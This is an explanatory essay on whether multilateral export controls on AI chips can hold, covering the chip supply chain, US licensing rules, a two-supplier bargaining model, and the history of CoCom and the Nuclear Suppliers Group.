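# Can international coordination on AI chip controls hold when states want different things?

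## How chip controls work and why they need several countries

Export controls on AI chips are government rules that forbid firms to export advanced chips, or the machines and know-how for making them, without a licence. The United States introduced the first broad set in October 2022, aimed at China, and has revised it repeatedly since. They are meant to limit a rival's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Governments have long controlled other dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) in much the same way.

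Chips are the easiest for a government to control of all the things an AI developer needs. Training data, algorithms and finished models are files, which anyone who has them can copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that set compute apart: it is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a government can keep chips from a buyer; and quantifiable, because engineers can count operations. Compute governance means influencing AI development by controlling, counting or setting conditions on access to compute.

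Excludability is the fragile property because it holds only if every supplier of the chip cooperates, and the suppliers are in several countries that want different things. Producing states, whose firms make chips, machines or inputs that others cannot easily replace, earn money from the sales that controls forbid. Importing states rely on others for their advanced chips and want a steady supply. The target state wants the controls lifted and meanwhile looks for ways around them.

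### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design, a set of files that specify the layout of billions of transistors. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, names chip design as an American strength. Nvidia, the best-known designer, owns no chip factories and sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms.

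The foundry prints the design onto silicon wafers by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, layer after layer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The best of these, immersion DUV machines, sharpen the image with water between the lens and the wafer. A chipmaker without EUV can print finer features than one exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Chinese firms do this, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, an article on controls over chipmaking equipment. Japan makes other machines that a foundry needs. Foundries also use light-sensitive chemicals and speciality gases, and according to Just Security,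 the American rules have a significant gap in this area.

Taiwan dominates chip fabrication. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took 75% of world foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Lahiri's *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had about 6.4%, SMIC of China about 5%, UMC of Taiwan about 4% and the American firm GlobalFoundries roughly 3%. These figures cover all chips, including simple power-management parts, so TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher. China's three largest foundries together had about 8.5% in the second quarter, down from a high of about 9.7% in 2022, according to TrendForce figures in 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). Those firms have built a lot of capacity for older kinds of chip, while demand has grown fastest for advanced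 ones. Some of TSMC's production has moved to Arizona, where its plant already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The processor needs fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of ordinary memory chips, called DRAM. South Korea's SK hynix earned an estimated 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The two Korean firms therefore hold more than four-fifths of the market. China is further along in DRAM as a whole, where its largest maker, CXMT, had 9% of the global market in the third quarter, behind Samsung with 38%, SK hynix with 29% and Micron with 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

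Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base. TSMC also does this work, under the name CoWoS, and added capacity for it in the third quarter. Independent assembly and test firms package chips as well. The finished parts are then installed in servers, which go into data centres. The concentration ends at this last stage, because any country with enough electricity and money can host a data centre. Customers elsewhere can use its chips over a network, and a US rule of November 2026 addresses this remote access.

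No single country controls the whole chip supply chain. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer. A government's power to restrict sales at any stage depends on who else supplies the same product. The Dutch government can stop the sale of EUV machines by itself because no other country makes them. The American government cannot do the same with memory by restricting Micron, because Samsung and SK hynix could take over the orders. Replacing a restricted supplier in this way is called backfilling, and it is the main reason controls need several countries.

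### What a licence does

A licence is permission for a transaction. The exporter tells the government what it wants to send, to whom and for what use, and officials approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles licences for dual-use goods.

CSIS distinguishes four grounds on which BIS can require a licence. The first is that the item is on a control list. The second is that the buyer is on the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that BIS regards as a security or foreign-policy concern. The third is the intended use. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send even otherwise uncontrolled items to China if the items will help to make advanced chips there. The fourth is the involvement of US citizens or firms, who need a licence to support such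 production with their services even if no American goods are involved.

The standard officials use to review licence applications matters as much as the licence requirement itself. An applicant can expect refusal under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It also attached conditions to approval, so a licence can limit quantities and bind the recipient as well as grant permission. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to US customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also check its own customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.

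To decide which chips fall under which policy, BIS uses a number called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. If it also does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, that speed gives the same TPP, so a maker gains nothing by advertising one speed over the other. The January 2026 change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000.

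TPP also adds up across chips, which lets a regulator set a limit for a whole data centre. The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12 million TPP, about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That makes 16,000 per chip. An older White House estimate, which the law firm Morrison Foerster repeats in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or some 15,800 each. (American documents of late 2026 speak of "super intelligence", or SI, chips where most people say AI chips.)

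Chip designers can get around a numerical limit by aiming just below it. After October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that, in BIS's judgement, gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS widened its definition a year later. By then, Chinese firms had been able to buy one of these chips, the H800, and CSIS reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s.

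### How US law reaches goods made abroad

Many AI chips go from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in a third country without entering the United States, so a control on shipments from American soil would not cover them. Two rules extend US law to such goods.

Whether the foreign direct product rule covers an item depends on how a firm made it. The November 2024 text of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* includes a version for advanced chips, which covers an item only if it meets two tests.

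1. The product test. The item is a listed chip or computer, and it is either the direct product of listed technology or software under US jurisdiction, or the output of a plant with a "major component" that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.
2. The destination test. The seller knows that the item is going to one of a set of listed countries, China among them, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is on that embargo list too.

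Suppose a firm in Singapore designs an advanced chip, and a Taiwanese foundry makes it using one essential machine built on listed American technology. Selling that chip to a company in Beijing would require an American licence, even though no American takes part in the sale.

The de minimis rule depends on what the item contains. The exporter works out the share of US content with a formula that CustomsMobile, a site that reprints trade regulations, gives as follows:

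US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100

BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*, in its January 2025 text, normally leaves a foreign-made product outside US export law if controlled American content makes up 25% or less of its value. That limit applies to most destinations, including China, but it drops to 10% for a short list of embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. A foreign machine worth $100 million with $20 million of controlled American parts can therefore normally go to China without US permission, but not to Iran.

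Certain chipmaking machines bound for China have no minimum threshold for US content, so a single US-origin chip of any value brings them under US law. CSIS points out that BIS counts a chip as US-origin if American machines helped to make it, which covers practically every chip in the world. The same regulation lifts the zero threshold for certain lithography machines if the exporting country has put them on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023. A state can therefore keep control of the decision by adopting its own control.

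On paper, US rules cover nearly all advanced chips and much of the equipment that makes them, but BIS depends on foreign firms to trace the origins of their products and comply, and on foreign governments to allow this and help. According to Just Security, enforcement of the foreign direct product rule stayed limited where allies had not aligned their own regulations. Ansari argues more broadly that chip controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and to detect diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a user or country the licence did not allow. The controls themselves provide no means of doing either.

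### Acting alone or together

A control is unilateral when one state imposes it alone, plurilateral when a small group of states coordinates on a narrow set of goods, and multilateral when a broad membership agrees on common lists for general use. Unilateral controls are quick, and the US government used them in October 2022, but an American official later conceded to Reuters that they "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Multilateral lists bind more suppliers but need the consent of many governments, some of them close to the target. The United States has therefore sought plurilateral arrangements on chips, beginning with the Netherlands and Japan in 2023.

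CSIS compared the allies' legal powers to join the controls and found that most have no counterpart to the foreign direct product rule or to the American controls on services. Where allies have end-user lists, these are narrower than the Entity List. But allies can generally add chips and chipmaking machines to their national control lists without waiting for a multilateral decision. CSIS attributes only part of the gap between allied and American controls to weak legal powers, and the rest to enforcement capacity and willingness.

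A state's willingness to cooperate with chip controls depends on the kind of agreement. In a supplier coalition, producing states agree to withhold something from a target. The target has not consented, so it has strong reasons to evade the controls, build its own industry and punish the coalition's members. In a reciprocal agreement, rivals accept the same limits in exchange for each other's restraint. Inspection is then conceivable, because a state may open its own data centres to get assurance about its rival. Current chip controls come from supplier coalitions or from one supplier acting alone. Reciprocal agreements on compute exist only as proposals, several of them modelled on nuclear treaties.

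### An invented example with two suppliers

Members of a supplier coalition can share an aim and still disagree, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppliers A and B each earn 6 a year from sales to a target. The target goes without the goods only if both suppliers withhold them, an outcome worth 12 a year to A and 4 to B. If A withholds alone, B takes over A's sales and keeps its own.

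| | A receives | B receives | A, compared with both selling | B, compared with both selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both withhold | 12 | 4 | +6 | −2 |
| A withholds, B sells | 0 | 12 | −6 | +6 |

Suppliers A and B both see some value in denial, but B still loses by joining because it gains 4 in security and gives up 6 in sales. Together the two suppliers gain 4 by withholding, so A could compensate B and still gain. How much compensation B needs depends on what A will do if B refuses.

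If A withholds whatever B does, B gets 4 for joining and 12 for selling to the whole market, so it will sell unless it receives a payment or faces a penalty of more than 8. A gains only 6 from joint withholding compared with both selling, so a payment that large would leave A worse off than if both had kept selling. If A will resume selling as soon as B sells, B gets 4 for joining and 6 for selling, so a payment or penalty of more than 2 is enough, and A can easily afford such a payment. A's threat to resume selling is also believable in this example, since A earns 6 by going back to the market and nothing by staying out alone.

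This result is awkward for a government that regards a control as a matter of national security. The more firmly it promises not to sell, whatever others do, the more its partners can earn by refusing to join, and the more it must pay or threaten to bring them in. Resuming sales gives a partner a reason to hold back only if the decision depends on the partner's conduct, not on the supplier's own commercial interests. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, describes reports of disagreement inside the Trump administration over Nvidia's sales to China and argues that they made allies doubt American resolve. Park also argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allied economies (B's −2 in the example).

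So far A has noticed B's sales at once. Let *q* be the fraction of B's selling that A detects and answers, and *p* the payment, which B keeps until A finds out. Undetected, B receives 12 plus *p*; once A finds out and resumes selling, B receives 6 and loses the payment. B will withhold only if

4 + *p* > 6*q* + (1 − *q*)(12 + *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 8/*q* − 6.

With perfect detection, this gives 2, as before. If A detects four-fifths of B's sales, B needs more than 4. At two-thirds B needs more than 6, which is all that A gains, and at one-half more than 10. Below two-thirds, therefore, compensating B for cooperating is no longer worthwhile for A. If A withholds regardless, the requirement is 8/*q*, or 16 when A detects half. The same formulas hold for a penalty that falls only on sales A detects. A penalty can exceed A's own gain, but it leaves B worse off than with no control, which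 gives B a lasting reason to look for a way out.

A slow response has the same effect as poor detection. If the arrangement is to last ten years and A takes two years to notice and respond, *q* is 0.8. A delay in imposing the controls causes a different problem because it lets the target stockpile, as Chinese firms did with older immersion DUV machines before Dutch rules matched the American ones. In the example, denial is worth 16 to the two suppliers together and costs them 12 in sales. If stockpiles or the target's own production remove more than a quarter of the value of denial, the suppliers jointly lose by withholding, and no payment between them can make both better off.

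Real coalitions have more than two members, and the target can make offers and threats of its own. As the Netherlands moved closer to the American controls, China's ambassador there warned of consequences. Such a threat lowers B's payoff from withholding, so B needs that much more in return for cooperating.

### Five questions for each case

The example suggests what to ask of any attempt to coordinate controls:

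1. Who pays? Lost sales, retaliation and the expense of checking customers may fall on different states, and on firms rather than governments.
2. Who gains? The state that values denial most may not be the one that gives up most for it, and a supplier outside the arrangement can profit by backfilling.
3. Who decides what to control and whom to license, and can one member block a change or act without the others?
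4. How do members find breaches, and what happens to a firm or state that commits one?
5. What happened? The target may have gone without the goods or found another source, and the members may have stayed in or left.

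## CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc (1949–1994)

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc and China. It began work in 1950 and closed in 1994. Some analysts who want a coalition on chip controls take it as their model because it lasted more than forty years even though its members argued constantly about how much to restrict.

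American officials began to enlist West European governments in 1948. The Berlin crisis, the communist victory in China and the first Soviet atomic test made the talks more urgent, and in November 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg agreed on a framework. Norway, Denmark, Canada, West Germany, Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey had joined CoCom by 1953, and Spain and Australia brought the total to seventeen in the 1980s. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the goods on CoCom's lists but stayed outside to protect their neutrality. They cooperated informally and not always predictably.

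### A committee without a treaty

CoCom's members had a gentlemen's agreement, but no legal duty, to follow licensing rules that all of them had approved, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). There was no treaty or executive agreement behind CoCom, and the members probably never signed a founding document. They also kept the committee's work secret. West German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because other members, notably the French, would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

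The members kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers and jet engines. Some of these items were embargoed, so a member needed every other member's permission to sell them. Members could sell others up to a set quantity. They could sell the least restricted items as long as they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to CoCom.

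By one estimate that OTA reproduces, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut it from 265 to 170 in 1954, after the fighting had stopped, and it stood at 149 in 1976. (An item could be a broad class of equipment, so these totals are only a rough guide to how much trade the embargo stopped.)

Any change to CoCom's control lists needed every member's consent. In *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), a panel of the US National Academies accepted this rule for adding items, since every member had to enforce the controls, but criticised it for removing them, because one objector could keep a control in force after the other members had stopped believing in it. It warned that those members might then claim to support the control but enforce it laxly.

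A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, and a government that supported the sale asked CoCom for an exception. Delegates met in Paris every week to consider these requests. Any member could block a sale, but members seldom did. In 1977, they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those rejected. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

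The United States was the strictest member of CoCom and also requested the most exceptions to the embargo. American firms accounted for 358 of the 836 exceptions that OTA counts as approved in 1977, largely because they led the world in computers, which appeared often on the embargo list. The United States also missed the 18-day deadline for answering other countries' requests more often than any other member. Some foreign officials and businessmen concluded that Washington was holding up their sales to help its own exporters. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of this on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none, but the suspicion itself harmed the alliance.

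A government could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with a sale that CoCom had refused. Members did this only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years, according to a State Department official whom OTA consulted. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee and settled them at a high political level, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

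Enforcement was up to each member, and CoCom could not fine firms or punish governments. Members differed widely in how hard they policed their own exporters, and few checked on buyers in other Western countries, who could pass the goods on to the East. The National Academies panel called the monitoring of exports to third countries the weakest link in the system. Commercial rivalry partly made up for this. West German and French officials told OTA that firms watched their foreign competitors closely for sales that broke the rules, because those sales took business from them.

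### What kept the allies in

The United States wanted wider restrictions than its allies did and had less to lose from them. In *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990), Michael Mastanduno attributes the disagreement to different views of how much Eastern trade mattered economically, how useful it was to restrict that trade, and how it affected national security. The Soviet bloc bought less than 1% of American exports in 1985, according to *Balancing the National Interest*, the National Academies' summary of a 1987 panel study. France and West Germany valued their Eastern sales for the jobs and for better relations with Moscow.

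In the early years, American money far outweighed those sales. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from OTA.

| | 1949 | 1952 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic and military aid to Western Europe | 6,276 | 2,363 | 2,008 |
| West European exports to Eastern Europe | 832 | 743 | 1,100 |
| West European imports from Eastern Europe | 1,012 | 995 | 1,358 |

American aid to Western Europe in 1949 was about seven and a half times the region's earnings from exports to the East. Washington had many other reasons to give the aid, but governments that depended on it had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington over machine tools. In the two-supplier example, the aid corresponds to a payment well above B's lost sales. By 1955, Western Europe's trade with the East exceeded the aid.

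The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end American aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but no president carried out the threat. The act let the president continue aid if stopping it would harm American security, and an exception approved in CoCom gave him grounds to do so. American delegates could therefore approve a sale and spare their government from having to punish an ally. The Office of Technology Assessment could not say whether the unused penalty had deterred sales or had been too damaging to apply.

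By 1979, this leverage was gone, but no member had left. The members all agreed on withholding weapons and tolerated the argument over dual-use goods. Some also found the committee convenient. Japan depended on American military protection and had a territorial dispute with the Soviet Union, and it could use CoCom's list as an excuse when Moscow or Beijing asked for something Japan preferred not to sell. Each government also had an interest in restraining the others. Officials in Bonn, for example, thought that Japanese firms would be less careful without CoCom.

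Washington still had specific ways to press its allies. In 1973, the West German firm Kraftwerk Union agreed on the economic terms for a $600 million nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975. West Germany imported enriched uranium from the United States and feared that Washington would cut off the supply. In March 1976, Bonn announced that the project was over, officially because it could not agree with Moscow on electricity supplies to West Berlin. Many observers suspected that the American objections were the deciding factor.

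Pressure on allies did not stop their firms from making sales that the United States alone had refused. In July 1978, President Carter denied the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but a French company got the contract.

### China and Britain's break in 1957

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee and restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. The extra restrictions, called the China differential, covered about 200 items. They added no burden for the United States, which already banned nearly all trade with China. But Britain and Japan wanted access to the Chinese market, and Britain also had to consider Hong Kong, a colony that depended on trade with the mainland.

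British ministers argued that embargoing more goods to China than to the Soviet Union achieved little after the Korean War, because the Soviet Union could buy the goods and pass them on to China. Talks on a compromise failed. On 30 May 1957, Britain announced that it would apply the Soviet list to China. Other members followed, and the China Committee ceased to operate as a separate body. The United States kept its own embargo on China until the early 1970s.

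American delegates could use their veto to stop CoCom from relaxing the rule, but they could not make Britain follow it. Britain dropped the part of the arrangement it objected to and stayed in the rest, which it could do because CoCom had no treaty to breach. This did less damage than leaving CoCom altogether. The members also remained wary of treating target countries differently. In 1979, OTA found West German officials worried that a new differential, this time in China's favour, could break up CoCom. Members nevertheless agreed in 1985 to handle exceptions for China faster.

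### The pipeline disputes of 1962 and 1982

The United States twice tried to stop its allies from supplying a Soviet pipeline. The first time, in November 1962, it sought an embargo on wide steel pipe for the Friendship pipeline, which was to carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe. American officials took the proposal to NATO because they knew Britain would block it in CoCom. West Germany, which was more exposed to American pressure than the other allies, forced its firms to cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the embargo, and competitors in Italy and Japan also kept selling. OTA concluded that the pipeline was finished only a year late and that the embargo had spurred the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

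The 1982 dispute went further because the United States applied its own law to firms in Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres that would bring Siberian gas towards Western Europe. European firms had contracts for the pipe and the compressor stations, and some depended on American turbine technology. On 18 June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences, even for contracts already signed. Today's foreign direct product rule uses much the same legal idea.

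European governments told their firms to deliver equipment for the Soviet pipeline. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and Britain gave similar orders under a 1980 law against foreign interference in its trade. The US Commerce Department penalised firms that obeyed these orders by cutting off their access to American oil and gas technology. Europeans also pointed out that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan lifted the measures on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them, and the Soviet Union completed the pipeline.

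The extension failed because each firm had to break either American law or an order from its own government, and its own government had more direct power over it. The extension also had little to do with the shared purpose of CoCom's members, which was to withhold goods of military value. Reagan was punishing the Soviet Union for events in Poland. The National Academies panel thought that the two features of US policy that most impeded cooperation were sanctions of this kind, imposed without proper consultation, and American claims to jurisdiction over goods abroad.

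CoCom was stronger after the pipeline quarrel than before it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States had already persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union. In January 1982, CoCom held its first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years, and it held more high-level meetings in 1983 and 1985. The members added machine tools, robotics and semiconductor manufacturing equipment to the control list. They also ended a ten-year argument about computers by removing the less powerful ones from it. Governments that had refused to obey American law over the pipeline accepted stricter joint controls when they had a say in them.

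### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known breach involved machines for shaping ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker half owned by the electronics company Toshiba, supplied eight of them to the Soviet Union between 1982 and 1984. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The most advanced machines could move along nine axes at once, so the embargo clearly covered them. When a trading company called Wako applied for the Japanese export permit, it described the goods as a large vertical lathe, and the trade ministry in Tokyo believed it.

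A Wako employee, Hitori Kumagai, informed on the companies; no inspector had discovered the sale. The US government learned of it at the end of 1986, about four years after the exports began. In the two-supplier example, a four-year delay in a ten-year arrangement makes *q* 0.6, which is below the two-thirds needed to make it worthwhile for A to pay B to cooperate.

The United States told Japan about the case in March 1987, and Japanese police arrested two executives in May. A year later, a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, roughly $16,000 at the time, and gave the two men suspended sentences of ten months and one year. Toshiba's chairman and president both resigned. In the summer of 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with hammers outside the US Capitol. Congress imposed harsher penalties than the Japanese court in 1988, barring imports from Toshiba Machine,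 and federal purchases from its parent company, for three years. It imposed similar penalties on Kongsberg. The threat of losing American customers, which only the United States could make, was a far stronger deterrent than anything in Japanese law.

How much the machines helped Soviet submarines is still disputed. The Pentagon held that they had let Soviet shipyards make quieter propellers, which made submarines harder to track. Congressman Duncan Hunter said that American submarines could now detect Soviet ones at only half the previous range, and that the United States would need 30 new submarines, at a cost of $30 billion, to compensate. Sceptics replied that quieter Soviet submarines had appeared before the first Toshiba machine arrived. The Norwegian police also reported that about 140 machine tools with Kongsberg controls, mostly from West European makers, had gone to the Soviet Union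 since 1974. Three French ones had gone in the 1970s to the same Leningrad shipyard that received Toshiba's. The Toshiba machines were better and probably did help, but nobody has been able to separate their effect from that of the earlier machines and Soviet design work, and Hunter's $30 billion covers the whole improvement.

The affair did lead to stronger national controls. A defender of American policy told Multinational Monitor (1987) that Japan and Norway were strengthening control systems that had been weak. He argued that cutting such countries off from American goods would have been pointless, since Japanese, German or French firms made almost all the same products and could keep selling them to the East.

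### The effect on Soviet technology

*Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's history of CoCom, examines how its members achieved effective cooperation between 1949 and 1990. Effective cooperation does not prove that the embargo harmed the Soviet bloc, but the National Academies panel had unusually good evidence on that question. In 1981, French intelligence obtained the Farewell papers, Soviet documents that described the plans and budget for acquiring Western technology.

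The papers show that the Soviet Union set aside the equivalent of well over $1 billion to acquire Western technology in 1980 alone, and that it met more than 3,500 specific requests from its industrial ministries between 1976 and 1980. About 70% of the Western items it sought and obtained were under some form of export control, both in 1976–80 and in 1981–85, when Western controls were tighter. This figure covers only items that got through, so it doesn't show what share of attempts the controls stopped.

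Other evidence suggests that controls slowed the Soviet Union down. Its agencies met only about a third of their requirements in any one year, and Western intelligence estimated that they paid at least twice the market price for goods they bought illegally. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the 1987 study, concluded that controls raised the cost of acquiring technology but rarely defeated a determined, well-funded effort completely. Controls could do nothing against espionage, which supplied a large part of what the Soviet Union gained.

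The panel judged the Soviet Union to be 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and not catching up. It attributed this partly to the Soviet economy, which had no vigorous commercial sector to drive innovation, so the gap can't all be credited to CoCom. Dependence on copied Western equipment may also have widened the gap, since much of it was out of date by the time Soviet engineers had mastered it.

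The Pentagon sponsored the one serious attempt to estimate the benefits of the controls in dollars. In 1985, its analysts gave military and technical experts some 2,000 export applications, most of which the United States had rejected, and asked which ones mattered. The experts picked 79. The analysts estimated that approving these would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year over 13 years and cost NATO about as much in extra defence spending. But they assumed that the Soviet Union went without the items in rejected applications, and did not check whether it could have bought them elsewhere or made use of them. The panel asked for the underlying data but never received them.

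Some contemporaries thought that CoCom made little difference. When OTA asked officials in West Germany, France and Japan whether anything would change without it, the general answer was "yes, but not much". They said their governments would still control weapons, and businessmen added that the Soviet Union had too few exports to pay for large imports of technology. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* called the attempt to control goods that many countries made "increasingly futile". Others told OTA that the embargo had kept the Soviet Union from becoming a more formidable military power. The evidence best supports a middle view, that CoCom imposed delay and expense, mostly over a narrow range of goods.

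In discussing that narrow range, the panel found that the Soviet Union gained little from taking apart an advanced chip, because it could seldom work out how to make one. A few manufacturing machines were much more valuable, since each could produce large quantities of other hardware. The panel called these machines keystone equipment and reported a prevalent American view that controls should concentrate on them.

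The system reached far beyond such equipment, and American exporters bore much of the cost. In 1985, about 40% of US exports of non-military manufactured goods, worth $62 billion, needed a licence, and nine in ten individual applications were for sales outside the communist bloc. In a survey of 170 companies, 52% said they had lost sales in the previous year mainly because of controls. Companies had a motive to blame the rules, but the panel also found independent evidence that American makers of analytic instruments had lost exports worth about 10% of their foreign sales to competitors in countries without the same controls.

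### Why CoCom ended

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc broke up. In June 1990, with communist governments gone from most of Eastern Europe, the members removed 30 entries from the industrial list and agreed to draw up a much shorter "core list". In 1992, they agreed to cooperate with the former Soviet states on export controls. Those states were now potential partners and markets, and the members had little interest in an embargo that treated them as enemies. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996.

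CoCom had also been losing control of supply. *Elements of a New Response*, a chapter in a later National Academies study, examined CoCom's campaign, begun in 1984, to win the cooperation of other producing states. Asian governments had no strong quarrel with the Soviet Union and mostly saw cooperation as a way to placate Washington. The United States threatened to restrict sales to countries that refused, but its licensing record shows that the threat was empty. Taiwan had no agreement with any CoCom member and no formal export controls, yet in 1989 the United States approved 4,960 applications for exports to Taiwan and rejected 12. American firms needed the Taiwanese market, and Taiwan could buy from other suppliers.

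### How far the comparison with chips goes

CoCom's members traded far less with the Soviet bloc than they do with China today. China took about 7% of American goods exports in 2024, against less than 1% for the whole Soviet bloc in 1985, and it accounts for a far higher share of sales for many makers of chips and chipmaking machines. The Soviet Union also had trouble paying for what it wanted, which limited the sales that CoCom's members gave up, whereas China has no such trouble. China can also retaliate against a government that joins an embargo in ways the Soviet Union could not, because other countries depend on Chinese goods.

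The United States also had more to offer in 1950, when it was paying for much of Western Europe's recovery. Its allies agreed that the Soviet Union threatened them, and even at the height of the pipeline quarrel, no CoCom member seriously disputed that Soviet access to advanced Western technology was a military danger. American partners today receive no comparable aid for joining chip controls, and they differ more over how dangerous China is. The MATCH Act, a bill to make allies align with American controls, relies on pressure instead.

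Supply conditions favour chip controls more than they favoured CoCom. CoCom tried to restrict thousands of products that firms in many countries could make, and by 1987 the National Academies panel considered it impractical to control mass-market goods such as ordinary memory chips and personal computers. The most advanced lithography machines, by contrast, come from one company in one country. They also fit the panel's definition of keystone equipment, so withholding a few of them can hold back a whole industry.

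The 1962 pipe embargo showed that how long such a control lasts depends on what the target can build for itself. China is much stronger in electronics than the Soviet Union ever was, and it has large chipmakers of its own.

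## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Wassenaar Arrangement are informal groups of exporting states that agree on common lists of goods to control. The NSG has covered nuclear exports since 1975, and Wassenaar has covered conventional arms and dual-use goods since 1996. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts them among four multilateral export control regimes. The other two are the Australia Group, for goods useful in chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. All four decide by consensus, so a single member can block a change to a list.

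Both groups include rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the NSG during the Cold War, Russia was a founding member of Wassenaar, and China joined the NSG in 2004. Unlike CoCom, which had a target that all its members recognised, the two later groups name no target and try to keep dangerous goods from any buyer who might misuse them.

### From India's test to the trigger list

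In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors had been checking it. India called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but other suppliers could still win customers by asking less about how their exports would be used.

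Seven nuclear suppliers began to meet in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. By 1977 the group had grown to fifteen and agreed on guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites, published in 1978. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree because neither wanted more states to have nuclear weapons. The rules also did little to constrain them, since both could already make everything the rules covered.

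The guidelines center on a trigger list, which covers nuclear material, reactors, and equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used fuel. Exporting any of these items triggers conditions for the buyer. Its government must promise not to use them for an explosive, and it must protect them against theft and accept IAEA safeguards. Under safeguards, a state reports how much nuclear material it holds, and inspectors check the reports by measuring samples, sealing containers and installing cameras. The buyer may pass the goods on only to someone who accepts the same terms. Suppliers also agreed to show restraint in exporting enrichment and plutonium-separation plants, which can make bomb material directly.

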